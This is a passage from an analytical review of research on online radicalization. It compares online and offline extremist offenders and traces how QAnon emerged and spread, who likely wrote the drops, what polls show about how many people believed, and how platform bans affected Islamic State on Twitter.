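The pandemic explains at most part of the recent rise. Of the 64 people sentenced between 2019 and 2021, 42 were sentenced before the first national lockdown. A change in the kinds of crime that reached the courts may matter more. In the mainly online group, 57% had committed their offence entirely online, and its most common offences were spreading terrorist material, stirring up racial hatred and encouraging terrorism. If the police pursue more people for what they post, more convicted extremists will have radicalized online, even if the internet has become no more persuasive. Kenyon and colleagues add that assessors have also begun to focus more on the internet.

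These figures and the interviews show that some people join violent movements without meeting a member in person. People who radicalize with no human contact at all, even online, seem to be much rarer.

### Whether online radicals attack less

People who radicalized mainly online were the least likely to be attackers. Kenyon and colleagues count as an attacker anyone who attacked people or property, or who on the evidence would have done so if not stopped. In the mainly online group, 17 of 108 people were attackers, compared with 55 of 125 (44%) in the mainly offline group, though another table in the same report puts the offline share at 51%. About three of the 17 online attackers completed their plots, compared with about 32 of the 55 offline attackers.

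One explanation is that people who radicalize online lack help. Binder, Kenyon and Baker-Beall (2022), in *Lone Actor Terrorism*, suggest that the conditions that produce lone attackers also limit what they can do, because people who radicalize alone online often have few social connections offline. The prison assessors likewise thought the mainly online group had the least capability to cause serious harm.

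Another explanation is that extremists who are active online are easy to catch. The police or security services stopped all the failed plots in the mainly online group, and online attackers were much more likely than offline ones to have announced their intentions on the internet. Whittaker found a similar pattern in the United States. He counted an attack as successful if it went ahead and a journey as successful if the traveller reached Islamic State territory. The odds of success for people with an online network were 0.35 times those of people without one. At that ratio, if 60% of people without an online network succeeded, about 34% of people with one would. For people who learned or planned online, the odds ratio was 0.19.

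Whittaker's findings on lone offenders give some reason to prefer the explanation about detection. Lone offenders succeeded more often than the others and were less likely to have prepared online. Some seem to have attacked on impulse, which left the police little to find. But most lone offenders planned attacks, while many of the others were trying to travel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having help.

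Missing information may also partly explain the American odds ratios. People who reached Syria often have no court file, so much less is known about them, and Whittaker warns that this lack of information could skew his results. In a hypothetical example, 100 people succeed, 100 fail, and all 200 use the internet. If the files record internet use for 90 of the failures but only 60 of the successes, the odds ratio would be 0.17, even though internet use made no difference.

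The British comparison is also flawed because the two groups planned different kinds of attacks. None of the online attackers planned vandalism or an unarmed assault, while 28% of the offline plots involved one or the other. About two thirds of the online attackers planned to use a homemade bomb. Breaking windows is much easier than building a working bomb, so the gap in completed plots partly reflects the kinds of attacks planned.

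The smaller share of attackers among convicted online radicals also does not show that a person who radicalizes online is less dangerous than one who radicalizes offline. Suppose that 1,000 people radicalize online and 1,000 offline, and that 20 in each group plot an attack. Courts convict all 40 plotters. They also convict 105 of the other online radicals for things they posted, but only 25 of the other offline radicals for lesser crimes. Attackers then make up 16% of the convicted online radicals (20 of 125) and 44% of the convicted offline ones (20 of 45), the same shares as in the prison study, even though the two groups are equally dangerous.

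The practical finding still holds despite this objection. Prisoners who radicalized mainly online are less likely than other extremist prisoners to have planned an attack. A forecast for everyone who absorbs extremist material online would also require a count of everyone who absorbed it and broke no law.

### The people who are missing

None of these samples contains that larger group, because the researchers chose people who had joined a movement, been caught by the police or died carrying out an attack. Whittaker says that he had no control group and that researchers know little about how common the supposed online signs of radicalization are among everyone else. He found that 70% of his 231 cases had looked at ideological material online. If 70% of sympathizers who never broke the law had also looked at it, looking at it would not help tell the two groups apart. If only 10% of them had,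 it would be a strong warning sign, though not proof that the material had changed anyone.

Whittaker said in *Terrorists who use the internet are less successful* (2022), a Leiden University article about his doctoral research, that online radicalization "isn't as big as we think it is." He complained that blaming YouTube and Facebook lets politicians ignore racism and jihadist networks. He may be right, but his data can't show how large the internet's effect is.

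Surveys do include people who never became extremists. Wolfowicz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between passive exposure to radical content online and cognitive radicalization, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation between people (0.24 squared). Family, friends, personality and politics could therefore explain much of the variation, even if the correlation were due entirely to influence rather than self-selection.

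The case files also record actions far better than values. The nearest thing to a measure of values is the prison assessors' rating of engagement, which covers how closely a person identified with an extremist group or cause. Kenyon and colleagues found that engagement was lowest among people who had radicalized mainly online and highest among those who had radicalized both online and offline. The mixed group also had the strongest intent to commit violent extremist offences. Later convictions partly fit this ranking, with 10% of the mixed group committing a further terrorism offence, compared with 3% of the mainly online group and 2% of the mainly offline group. However, some of these people had been free for much longer than others, and some were still in prison.

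This is roughly what one would expect if people's values change more when a movement takes over more of their lives, as values did among the Polish migrants Bardi and colleagues followed. But an assessor may rate someone as more committed because the file says he belonged to a cell, whatever he privately believed.

Assessors also tended to rate people who had radicalized mainly online as more susceptible to indoctrination than those who had radicalized mainly offline. The internet may reach more suggestible people, or it may let recruiters spend longer with the suggestible people they find. Assessors may also be quicker to call someone suggestible after reading that strangers online changed his mind.

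The evidence on teenagers is also thin. Whittaker's 231 cases include only three people under 18, because American courts usually seal minors' records and he left out minors who had reached Iraq or Syria. The youngest person in the British prison study was 15 when sentenced, but the average age was 29. The prison reports also end in 2021, so they are a poor guide to children who have grown up with newer platforms.

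Some of the online networks that now draw in children work quite differently from Islamic State's recruiters. Members of 764, for example, befriend children, obtain intimate pictures or other secrets from them, and use these to blackmail them into hurting themselves or others. A frightened child may obey without coming to believe that any of it is right. Some victims may later adopt the network's outlook and recruit others, but they were coerced first, so they are poor evidence that persuasion alone can change someone's values from a distance.

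## How QAnon worked without a leader, 2017 to 2021

QAnon followers largely persuaded themselves and one another as they puzzled over "drops," short anonymous posts signed Q. Nobody blackmailed them into the movement, and no organization assigned recruiters to talk to them for months. In the story they built from the drops, President Donald Trump was secretly fighting a cabal of Satan-worshipping child abusers that included Democrats, celebrities and "deep state" officials. In a coming event called the Storm, the military would arrest the cabal's members, and tribunals would imprison or execute them.

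### From 4chan to Facebook

Q first posted on October 28, 2017, on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, in reply to a user who had predicted that Hillary Clinton would be arrested on the morning of October 30. Q described the supposed preparations and soon claimed that the authorities had already detained her. Almost nobody noticed the first post at the time. According to Bellingcat's *The Making of QAnon* (2021), users rediscovered it only two weeks later, after Q's other posts had found an audience.

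The board's users had already seen many supposed insiders, such as FBI Anon and White House Insider, and called them LARPers, after live action role-playing. Much of Q's story had also circulated before. In the summer of 2017, someone posting as Victory of the Light had promised mass arrests of "the Cabal" and revelations over the emergency broadcast system, and Q promised both again that autumn. Pizzagate, the theory that leading Democrats abused children and used restaurants as a front, had come up on the board at least 45,027 times in the year before Q appeared.

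The drops therefore can't have changed many beliefs among their first readers. Any large change would have to be among people who came across the story later and elsewhere.

A handful of promoters brought Q's posts to a wider audience. Two 4chan moderators, Coleman Rogers and the South African software developer Paul Furber, contacted Tracy Diaz, a minor YouTube personality who had promoted Pizzagate. Mapping Militants Project's *QAnon* (2022) dates her first video about Q to November 3, 2017, six days after Q's first post. The three set up a forum on Reddit, which was much easier to use than 4chan, and it soon had 20,000 followers. In December, Jerome Corsi of InfoWars, a conspiracy-minded media company, began urging his audience to help with the "research." After Reddit closed the forum in March 2018, Rogers started a round-the-clock YouTube broadcast. By August 2020, 170 QAnon groups on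 Facebook had a total of about 4.5 million followers, though this may count some people more than once.

No sponsor is known to have paid these promoters, but some of their audiences did. By 2018, Diaz was living entirely on her patrons' money. Rogers and his wife, Christina Urso, asked viewers for donations, but Furber did not.

People who arrived later often saw a cleaned-up version of QAnon. OILab's *The Birth of QAnon*, a study of 764 early 4chan threads, describes websites that republished the drops without the racist content around them, and lifestyle influencers on Instagram who explained them. A follower could learn the whole story without visiting the board it came from.

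### Who wrote the drops

Q proved his or her identity with a tripcode, a signature that a website generates from a password. Around the start of December 2017, Q moved from 4chan to 8chan, a less moderated site that Jim Watkins owned and his son Ron administered. In January 2018 Furber, whose board on 8chan had been hosting the drops, announced that someone had hijacked Q. Whoever was then posting as Q publicly asked Ron Watkins to confirm that the account was genuine. Watkins did so at once, and Q declared that all future drops would appear only on 8chan.

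Two teams later tried to identify the author of the drops by stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Their software counted three-character sequences, such as the "nyb" in "anybody," because writers repeat these without noticing. *QAnon* (Roten, Studer and colleagues, 2021) compared the drops with texts by six people who had helped to publish or promote them. *Who could be behind QAnon?* (Cafiero and Camps, 2023) tested 13 candidates, including Trump. Both found that Ron Watkins was by far the closest match for the drops on 8chan after any early overlap with Furber.

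The evidence about who wrote the earliest drops is weaker. Cafiero and Camps found Furber to be the strongest candidate by a wide margin in their larger collection of texts, but he had no lead in a smaller, more controlled one. They have a good reason to prefer the larger collection, because the smaller one left out a book by Furber, and without it the software recognized him mainly by his swearing and racist insults. Roten and colleagues thought several people, probably including Furber, Urso and Watkins, had written the early drops together, but acknowledged that the author might not be among their suspects.

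The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Who is behind QAnon?*, a reprinted 2022 New York Times report, gives the French team's accuracy in tests as 99% for Watkins and 98% for Furber. These figures measure how well the software tells the candidates apart, not the probability that either man wrote the drops, since the true author may not be on the list. The two teams also shared text samples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The linguist Gerald McMenamin doubted that software could detect a person's writing habits beneath Q's put-on voice. That voice was odd, with questions making up 53% of the early text and 32% of the later text by length, compared with at most about 12% for any suspect. Two other specialists, David Hoover and Patrick Juola, found the results persuasive.

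Furber and Watkins both deny writing as Q. Furber argued that Q had influenced his writing style, but the samples include his tweets from Q's first days. Watkins briefly seemed to admit authorship in an HBO documentary, then laughed and took it back. Roten and colleagues add that the drops ended when he resigned from the site in November 2020, though Q actually posted until December 8. Watkins also controlled the system that verified Q's identity, which, together with the stylometry, makes him the likely main author from 2018. Furber's part is plausible but less certain.

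This should have been devastating for followers who thought Q was a senior military insider. It also shows how little the operation required of Q. The drops total a little over 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, spread over three years. Islamic State's supporters spent thousands of hours on Alex, the lonely Sunday school teacher in Washington State, but Q hardly had to talk to anyone because followers did nearly all the work.

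### From drop to doctrine

The media researchers Alice Marwick and William Partin spent months watching them do it. Their 2020 article for the Columbia Journalism Review, *QAnon shows that the age of alternative facts will not end*, follows drop 432, which Q posted on December 22, 2017. The drop misspelled "missile," leaving out an "i."

Followers began posting explanations almost immediately. One thought the misspelling stood for "Miss Lee," Euna Lee, a reporter whom North Korea captured in 2009 and Bill Clinton helped free. Another suggested that somebody had taken over a missile in flight. Others looked up "splash" and "fox three" in Air Force slang, found a weather blog's post about a possible launch off the coast of Washington State, compared a photograph with Google Maps, or searched flight-tracking records.

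Posters also rejected some sources. When one cited a Vice article, others dismissed it as too left-wing, and elsewhere they refused to rely on a blogger they considered too much of a conspiracy theorist. Q then returned to the thread and approved the post about Air Force slang, and the post's interpretation became part of the accepted doctrine.

Months later, followers made an image titled "Rogue Missile Attack Intercepted." In it, they combined six drops with other material to argue that someone had fired a missile at Air Force One in June 2018 and that the attack had failed at the last second. This made drop 432 look like a prophecy, although Q had not named a target or a date and followers settled on the event only after it had supposedly happened.

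Thousands of people could propose an interpretation, but far fewer could get one accepted. Q's approval was decisive. Without it, much depended on the bakers, the volunteers who managed the threads. When a thread reached a certain length and closed, a baker chose the "notables," the posts worth keeping, and few people read the thousands of others. An interpretation could also spread on Facebook or YouTube as a striking image or video, even if the original thread had never agreed on it. The crowd's taste probably mattered most there.

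Q's approval also taught followers how to look for hidden messages. *The Infrastructure of Conspiracy Theories* (Berg, 2024), a study of the main QAnon board based on observation and interviews, describes how followers interpreted a February 2018 photograph of Trump's notes for a meeting with survivors of a school shooting. The fifth point in the notes was "I hear you." One follower connected this to a recent drop containing the string "SIG_5 5_READ" and decided that Trump was telling QAnon's followers that he heard them. Q replied, "You are learning our comms." The bakers saved the exchange as a "proof," a model for newcomers to imitate.

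Later matches could be even looser. In April 2018, followers linked a drop to a Trump tweet because both contained several capital A's. The tweet was about Amazon, but they took it to mean that the authorities had arrested deep state operatives.

With rules like these, followers will find plenty of proofs by chance. Suppose a drop has ten odd details, followers compare each one with 200 news stories and tweets a day, and any pair has a one in 1,000 chance of looking like a match. They would find about two matches a day, and at least one on about 86% of days, even if the drop meant nothing. They would then post the matches and forget the roughly 1,998 comparisons that didn't match.

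### Why followers trusted their own findings

QAnon followers built a body of knowledge with its own experts, sources and standards, and used it in place of what universities and newspapers offered. Marwick and Partin call this "populist expertise." Hendrix (2022), in *Anti-Democratic “Participation”*, summarizes their fuller study of 20 Facebook groups and several message boards. Followers cited sources, built searchable archives, questioned each other's conclusions and told newcomers to think critically. The common view of them as gullible is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete.

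QAnon followers read mainstream news as well as fringe websites. Berg found that most of the articles on the board came from mainstream outlets, and that in 2020 users were about as likely to mark a mainstream article as notable as a fringe one. One follower told Berg that he did not trust CNN at all but sometimes watched it "just to hear what 'they' want me to think."

Followers handled sources carefully, asking whether a source was respectable by their standards and whether a reading fitted the rest of the story, but they seldom tested their beliefs by asking what would show that Q was a fraud. Marwick and Partin (2020) say in *The Construction of Alternative Facts* that QAnon research was meant to produce certainty, whereas many other conspiracy movements only spread doubt.

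Some game designers compared QAnon to alternate reality games (ARGs), which hide clues in the real world and let crowds of players solve them together. The designer Adrian Hon suggested in *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon* (August 2020) that QAnon might simply be fun. Berkowitz (2021), in *QAnon resembles the games I design*, describes players he sent into a basement to find an easy clue. Three scraps of wood on the floor happened to form an arrow pointing at a blank wall. The players were so sure the arrow was part of the puzzle that they picked up crowbars to take the wall apart, and the staff had to stop them.

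Apophenia is the tendency to see meaningful patterns in chance arrangements. It is a problem for game designers because it can lead players away from the real solution. QAnon had no solution, so nobody needed to steer followers back, and any chance pattern they noticed could become part of the plot.

Berkowitz thinks people trust such discoveries more than anything they are told, because "when you ‘figure it out yourself,’ you own it." He might be right for several reasons. People can resist an argument because they know somebody is trying to persuade them, but they have less reason to be on guard against their own ideas. Giving up an idea later means admitting that their work was worthless. They may also have won praise and friends by posting it. And a conclusion they reached themselves does not seem to depend on Q's honesty, so exposing Q need not refute it.

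The evidence for this comes mostly from game designers' experience and followers' accounts of themselves. One prominent follower, Valerie Gilbert, said the world had "opened up in Technicolor" for her. But neither Berkowitz nor Marwick and Partin compared people who decoded drops with similar people who were given the same conclusions. People who spent their evenings decoding were presumably keener from the start, which could explain any firmer belief among them.

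Berg's most dedicated researchers don't fit the theory neatly either. One told him that he had looked at nearly all the theories and almost all had failed, but he still cared about keeping up with new information. Years of work had apparently attached him more to the activity and the people he shared it with than to any conclusion. Many other followers never decoded anything and took their beliefs from finished videos and images, much as they might from a preacher. Making the discovery oneself may strengthen a belief, but it can't have been necessary for these followers to believe.

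### How QAnon differed from a cult

Journalists and some scholars have called QAnon a cult. The comparison is useful mainly for showing what QAnon lacked. Miller points out in *The “Who, What, and Why” of QAnon*, the introduction to a 2023 book of research on the movement, that it had no membership roll. Nobody could admit or expel followers, or notice when they left. Unlike the company NXIVM, QAnon did not usually hold incriminating information about its followers to stop them from leaving.

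QAnon also did not confine anyone. Followers lived at home, went to work and could leave by closing a browser window, although someone whose friends were all in the movement had something to lose by leaving. Unlike the prisoners Lifton studied, followers read the same news as everyone else, but they had learned to interpret it differently, so censorship was unnecessary.

Foertsch, Chakraborty and Joosse (2023), in *Asymmetric conflation*, reject the word "cult" on other grounds. Using a survey of 1,248 American adults and messages from QAnon servers, they conclude that QAnon was primarily a populist political movement that borrowed religious language. This finding is relevant to whether QAnon was a religion, but it is weak evidence on whether the movement controlled people, because the survey measured religion by whether a person took the Bible literally.

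At least one offshoot came closer to a high-control group. In November 2021, several hundred people gathered in Dallas, hoping that John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999, would appear. According to the Mapping Militants Project, about 100 stayed for more than two months with Michael Protzman, who had led them there. Many gave him large sums of money, and some abandoned their families. They now had a leader they could meet and lived among fellow believers, rather than just reading posts at home.

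But nobody could force most followers to stay. Their persistence is therefore better evidence that they were persuaded, or already wanted a story like this, than it would be if they had been under pressure, though it doesn't show which.

### Failed prophecy and the silence of Q

Q's predictions failed from the first week. Clinton was not arrested, and the mass arrests of Democrats predicted for November 2017 did not happen. Republicans did not sweep the 2018 midterm elections, and Trump lost in 2020.

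Q had told followers that "disinformation is necessary," so they could treat a false prediction as a trick on the enemy. Bellingcat notes that the slogan also let believers choose which parts of Q's messages to accept. Q's questions were safer than predictions because they could not turn out false. Followers also said "future proves past," meaning that later events would reveal what a drop had meant. OILab found that after dramatic events in Saudi Arabia in November 2017, users cited a vague drop from a few days earlier 12 times as proof of Q's foresight.

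In *Authoritarian Politics and Conspiracy Fictions*, Young and Boucher (2022) argue that believers found QAnon "truthful, rather than true," in the way that readers can find a novel truthful about how people behave. Someone convinced that the powerful are corrupt and protect one another could feel that the story was right about the world even though Clinton was not in prison. This would explain why fact-checking did so little. But Young and Boucher are literary scholars who worked mainly from Q's drops and other people's reporting, so they were interpreting what believers thought rather than measuring it.

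It also suggests that the story expressed values and resentments some followers already had. If so, a believer could drop any particular claim about Clinton without much change in what he cared about.

January 2021 was a harder test. Many QAnon supporters were in the crowd that stormed the Capitol on January 6, some expecting the Storm. Two weeks later Joe Biden became president, and Trump could no longer order the arrests. Q had not posted since December 8. Some followers despaired or began to doubt. Others extended the plan's timetable, often in more religious terms. QAnon channels on the messaging service Telegram grew markedly on inauguration day.

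Studies of followers who stayed can't show how many left. Those who explained away every failed prediction may have been a minority of everyone who once believed.

Berg found that Q's absence left those who remained on the main board with no one to settle disputes. Rival explanations of Q's silence multiplied. The bakers gradually took over, partly by following procedures that let people with conflicting theories keep working in the same place.

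Whether the movement had been leaderless before then depends on what a leader does. Miller calls Q its clear leader. Berg thinks several people probably used the name and compares it to a mask that each wearer could keep on only by guessing what the community wanted. Q could approve an interpretation, the promoters could choose what their audiences saw, and the Watkinses could decide whose posts carried Q's signature. These few people had considerable influence, but none of them could give a follower an order and expect obedience. When Q stopped writing, others kept producing doctrine though nobody replaced Q.

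## How many people believed QAnon and what it changed in them, 2018 to 2026

Estimates of the share of American adults who believed in QAnon range from 5% to 23%. With about 260 million adults in the country, that is a difference of more than 45 million people. Much of that difference comes from pollsters asking different questions.

The low estimates come from the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Adam Enders, who asked about QAnon by name. *Who Supports QAnon*, which they wrote with colleagues, uses six polls from August 2018 to October 2020 in which people rated the "QAnon movement" from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). The national average was 21 in August 2019, peaked at 25 in March 2020 and fell to 16 by October. Floridians rated the movement only two points above Fidel Castro. In the October poll, 7% agreed with the statement "I am a believer in QAnon."

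The high estimates come from the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), a polling organization. In March 2021 it asked 5,625 adults about three statements, none of which mentioned Q or QAnon. Based on their answers, PRRI's *Understanding QAnon’s Connection to American Politics, Religion, and Media Consumption* classified 14% of Americans as "QAnon believers." The table compares the three statements with questions from *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022).

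| Question or statement | Yes or agree | Date | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a believer in QANON?" | 6% | May 2021 | Uscinski and colleagues |
| Satan-worshipping pedophiles control the US government, media and financial worlds and run a global child sex trafficking operation | 15% | March 2021 | PRRI |
| Things are so far off track that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country | 15% | March 2021 | PRRI |
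| A storm is coming soon that will "sweep away the elites in power and restore the rightful leaders" | 20% | March 2021 | PRRI |
| Elites from government and Hollywood are engaged in a massive child sex trafficking racket | 34% | May 2021 | Uscinski and colleagues |
| A "deep state" in the government operates in secret and without oversight | 44% | May 2021 | Uscinski and colleagues |

When Uscinski and colleagues polled people in May 2021, respondents were nearly six times as likely to say that elites ran a trafficking racket as to call themselves QAnon believers. Since the researchers and the month were the same, the difference must come mainly from the wording of the questions.

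Many people held such beliefs without knowing the movement's name. Uscinski and Klofstad, in *Who supports QAnon*, cite a March 2020 Pew Research Center finding that 75% of Americans did not know what QAnon was. Some followers may also have refused the label once it became embarrassing.

People who had never followed Q probably agreed with some of PRRI's statements. The one about a storm doesn't mention Trump or the military, and 14% of Democrats and 25% of Black Protestants agreed with it. Probably few of them hoped Trump would arrest leading Democrats, and some may have taken the statement as religious prophecy. The statement about violence doesn't mention a conspiracy. PRRI adds up each person's answers to the three statements, so someone could count as a believer while rejecting one of them. Some believers apparently rejected the one about violence, because PRRI's *Christian Nationalism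 Across All 50 States* (2025) counts 19% of Americans as QAnon believers in 2024 but reports that only 17% agreed with that statement.

The answer options also affect the results. PRRI lets people agree or disagree "completely" or "mostly." Researchers at the University of California, Davis, put the same statement about violence to members of the same online panel, but they offered one way to disagree and three ways to agree, starting with "somewhat agree." In June 2024, 16% agreed in PRRI's survey. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that at about the same time, 8.1% of the Davis sample agreed strongly or very strongly and another 17.4% agreed somewhat. Support for the statement was therefore 8%, 16% or 25%, depending on which answers people could choose and which the researchers counted. Wintemute and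 colleagues disregard "somewhat agree" because people who are uncomfortable with a question may pick the first acceptable answer.

The better estimate of the movement's size is 5% to 7%. PRRI's figure measures how far a set of related ideas had spread, and calling everyone who held them a QAnon believer is misleading. Even 5% may be too high, because careless answers distort a poll more when the true number is small. If 3% of respondents chose yes or no at random, about half of them would choose yes, accounting for 1.5 of the 5 percentage points.

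### Whether belief grew

Uscinski and colleagues found that belief in QAnon was stable, and PRRI found that it was growing, but their data mostly cover different years. In Uscinski and colleagues' data, the share of people who answered yes when asked if they were believers went from 5% in August 2019 to 6% in May 2021, a change small enough to be due to chance. PRRI's series began in March 2021, two months before theirs ended.

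PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* reports that the share of people it counted as believers rose from 14% in March 2021 to 18% a year later. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the share reached 19% in September 2022, and FFRF, a secularist campaign group, cited PRRI's figure of 23% for 2023. The share fell back to 19% in 2024. Agreement with the statement about violence was within two percentage points of the share of believers each time, at 15%, 19%, 19%, 23% and 17%. That statement is one of the three in PRRI's measure, so changes in agreement with it probably account for part of the rise and fall.

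Answers to it depend heavily on who is president. Between 27% and 35% of Republicans agreed while Joe Biden was in office, but only 22% did in September 2025, after Trump's return, according to PRRI's *Trump's Unprecedented Actions Deepen Asymmetric Divides* (2025). Among all Americans, agreement fell to 14% in March 2025 and returned to 20% by December, according to PRRI's *2025 AVA Wave 4 Survey* (2026). Half of the December sample saw a version that said "everyday Americans" instead of "true American patriots," and 21% of them agreed, so the patriotic wording made almost no difference. PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026) found that agreement had also increased slightly among Democrats over the past year, presumably for reasons other than QAnon.

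The statement about Satan-worshipping pedophiles is much closer to QAnon's doctrine. The Davis researchers asked the same people about it each year. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* reports that 8.8% agreed strongly or very strongly in 2022, 8.7% in 2023 and 9.3% in 2024. The share who agreed "somewhat" rose a little more, from 13.5% to 15.4%. PRRI found a similar shift earlier. The share of Americans who completely rejected all three of its statements fell from 40% in March 2021 to 30% in March 2022, and the share who mostly disagreed rose by most of that amount. After 2021, somewhat fewer people dismissed these ideas outright, but there is little sign that many more held them firmly.

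### Who believed

Enders and colleagues used a national poll of 1,418 people in March 2020 to look for what set QAnon's supporters apart. They measured conspiracy thinking, a general tendency to see major events as the work of conspiracies, and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. With other characteristics held equal, people at the top of the conspiracy-thinking scale rated QAnon 10 points higher than people at the bottom. The difference was 23 points for the dark triad and 19 points for willingness to share false information online. Strong partisans and people who called themselves extremely liberal or conservative rated QAnon at most five points higher than people in the middle, on both the left and the right.

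PsyPost's *Scientists uncover a psychological factor that explains support for QAnon* describes related work in which Enders and Uscinski treat anti-establishment views as a key factor in support for QAnon. Enders mentions a tendency to see politics as a struggle between good and evil, which is a fair description of Q's story.

PRRI found a much larger difference between the parties than Enders and colleagues did. In March 2021 it classed as believers 23% of Republicans, 7% of Democrats, and 48% of people who most trusted far-right television news. Timing may partly explain the larger difference. Enders and colleagues asked how people felt about a movement while Trump was president, whereas PRRI asked about restoring "the rightful leaders" two months after he left office, when Republicans had an obvious reason to agree.

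The personality findings call for some caution. People who admit to spreading false stories online may also rate QAnon highly in a poll just for fun. All the characteristics in the researchers' model together explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

Still, these traits probably came before QAnon in most cases, which suggests that the movement mainly gave people a story that suited them. Uscinski and colleagues found no general increase in conspiracy thinking among Americans between 2012 and 2021. The share who agreed that elites run a child trafficking racket was 35% in October 2020 and 34% in May 2021, a period when many journalists thought QAnon was spreading rapidly. Uscinski and Enders (2021) argue in *Unfounded fears about sex trafficking did not begin with QAnon* that such fears are older than the movement and extend far beyond it.

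QAnon could still have converted several hundred thousand Americans without any of these polls detecting it, because one percentage point of American adults is about 2.6 million people. The total could also have stayed stable while equal numbers of people joined and left. But the polls make it unlikely that QAnon converted tens of millions, a number readers might infer from PRRI's label.

### Whether values changed

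Most of the survey questions can't show a change in values because they are about facts, such as whether a cabal runs the government, or predictions, such as whether the storm is coming. PRRI also found that 73% of QAnon believers thought the 2020 election had been stolen, compared with 29% of all Americans, and that 39% thought COVID-19 vaccines contained a surveillance microchip, compared with 9%. These are also beliefs about facts, and a person can adopt them without coming to care about anything new.

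The statement about violence comes closer to measuring a value. But it is about whether violence may be necessary given the state of the country, so people can change their answer because the government has changed. Many Republicans seem to have done so after Trump's re-election. In the Davis survey, strong or very strong agreement with the statement fell from 8.1% to 5.9% between 2024 and 2025. If people had come to think violence was right in itself, their answers should not have depended so much on who was in office.

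Enders and colleagues also found that people who felt warmer towards QAnon were more accepting of political violence, with a correlation of 0.34. The link was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for conspiracy thinking, personality and the other characteristics. It seems more likely that both attitudes appeal to the same sort of person than that QAnon taught its followers to approve of violence.

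Very few believers acted violently. Trump pardoned more than 1,500 people convicted over the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Even if all of them had followed QAnon, which is very unlikely, they would be about one in 10,000 of the Americans who called themselves believers in May 2021, and one in 24,000 of those PRRI classed as believers. QAnon illustrates the point Horgan and Borum make about terrorism, that people with radical opinions vastly outnumber people who act on them.

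The followers who acted may have differed from the rest in ways that had little to do with doctrine. Enders and colleagues, relying on a news report, write that many of the supporters who committed violence appeared to have psychological motives unrelated to party or ideology. If so, QAnon may have given some troubled people a target, which could make a movement dangerous even if it changed nobody's values.

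Families can sometimes see changes that a poll would miss, because they can compare a follower with the person they knew before. For *15% of Americans believe outlandish QAnon conspiracies*, PBS News Hour interviewed three people whose relationships had suffered because of far-right beliefs. But people who speak to reporters are usually those who had bad experiences. A quarrel about whether the president is fighting a Satanic cabal can also end a friendship even if neither person's values have changed.

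The people who gave up their families or large sums of money for Michael Protzman in Dallas are a more convincing example, because their priorities seem to have changed, not just their opinions about the Kennedys. But their daily lives had also changed far more than those of most followers. Knowing what they cared about after they left would help show whether their values had changed. Their values probably stayed the same if they stopped believing in the cabal and soon returned to the same family, faith and ambitions, but probably changed if they still wanted political enemies executed after losing the belief.

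### The movement after Q

Q stopped posting in December 2020 and did not resume until June 2022. In the meantime, followers had no common source of new material, and some turned to individual influencers such as Protzman. Openly supporting QAnon did not necessarily end a political career. More than 80 supporters sought nominations for Congress in 2020, and in 2022 more than a dozen candidates with a record of supporting it were on the general-election ballot for Congress or statewide office, Medill reported.

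Vice overstated QAnon's influence when it argued that many QAnon beliefs had become Republican orthodoxy, above all the belief in a stolen election, which Vice traced to QAnon's message board. Trump was calling elections rigged in 2016, before Q existed, and he had a far larger audience. In PRRI's surveys, the share of Americans who believed the 2020 election was stolen also changed little as the movement broke up, from 29% in March 2021 to 31% in September 2024.

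QAnon's remaining followers seem to have joined the campaign to contest elections. In *The election denial movement has a dangerous partner*, a report for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, Kaplan (2024) cites a leader of that campaign who claimed that the QAnon community was more "engaged" on the issue than ever. The leader had an interest in saying so, and the claim doesn't show how many people were involved.

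The theme of elite child abuse has also survived. In a Baylor University survey in the month after the 2024 election, 22% of respondents, including 47% of Trump voters, agreed that "Democrats are involved in elite sex-trafficking rings," according to Good Faith Media's *Baylor Study Links Religious Belief, Voting Patterns, and Conspiracy Thinking*. In PRRI's *2025 American Values Survey*, 19% called the controversy over the government's files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein a critical issue, while 45% thought it was not that important. Interest in Epstein is poor evidence of QAnon's influence because he was a real sex offender with powerful friends, and in a March 2020 survey by Uscinski and colleagues, half of Americans already said that someone had murdered him to cover up his network's crimes.

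## What happened when platforms removed the accounts, 2014 to 2024

From 2014 on, platforms removed Islamic State and QAnon accounts in large numbers. These purges offer evidence about what a movement needs to keep going, while polls mainly estimate how many people believe. Each purge was a rough natural experiment because it changed what people were exposed to for reasons other than their own choice. A movement that depends on meeting strangers on a big platform should shrink when it loses the platform, but if it depends mostly on people who are already committed, they should follow it elsewhere.

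After a platform removes accounts, fewer people might come across the material, fewer might be converted by it, or the people who stay might hold less extreme views. These results are easy to confuse, and nearly all the studies measure the first or something close to it.

### Islamic State on Twitter

In the first half of 2014, people could run into Islamic State propaganda on Twitter without looking for it, because supporters used automated accounts and posted under popular hashtags unrelated to the group. Suspensions had greatly reduced these chance encounters by the time Berger wrote his 2015 article for the Combating Terrorism Center. Supporters were still easy to find, but mostly for people who went looking.

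Many suspended users opened new accounts, so some counterterrorism professionals thought suspensions were futile. Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, checked this using a list of English-speaking accounts that one supporter kept so that suspended users could find each other again. In late August and September 2015, about 1.8% of the listed accounts disappeared each day, a rate that would remove about 42% within a month. The average number of followers leveled out at around 350, whereas a group of active Twitter users would normally gain followers. Berger and Perez also tracked the four users who had most often been suspended and returned. All four lost followers, and two of them stayed online for several days without getting near their earlier numbers. The sample is small, but it contradicts the idea that suspended users fully recover their following.

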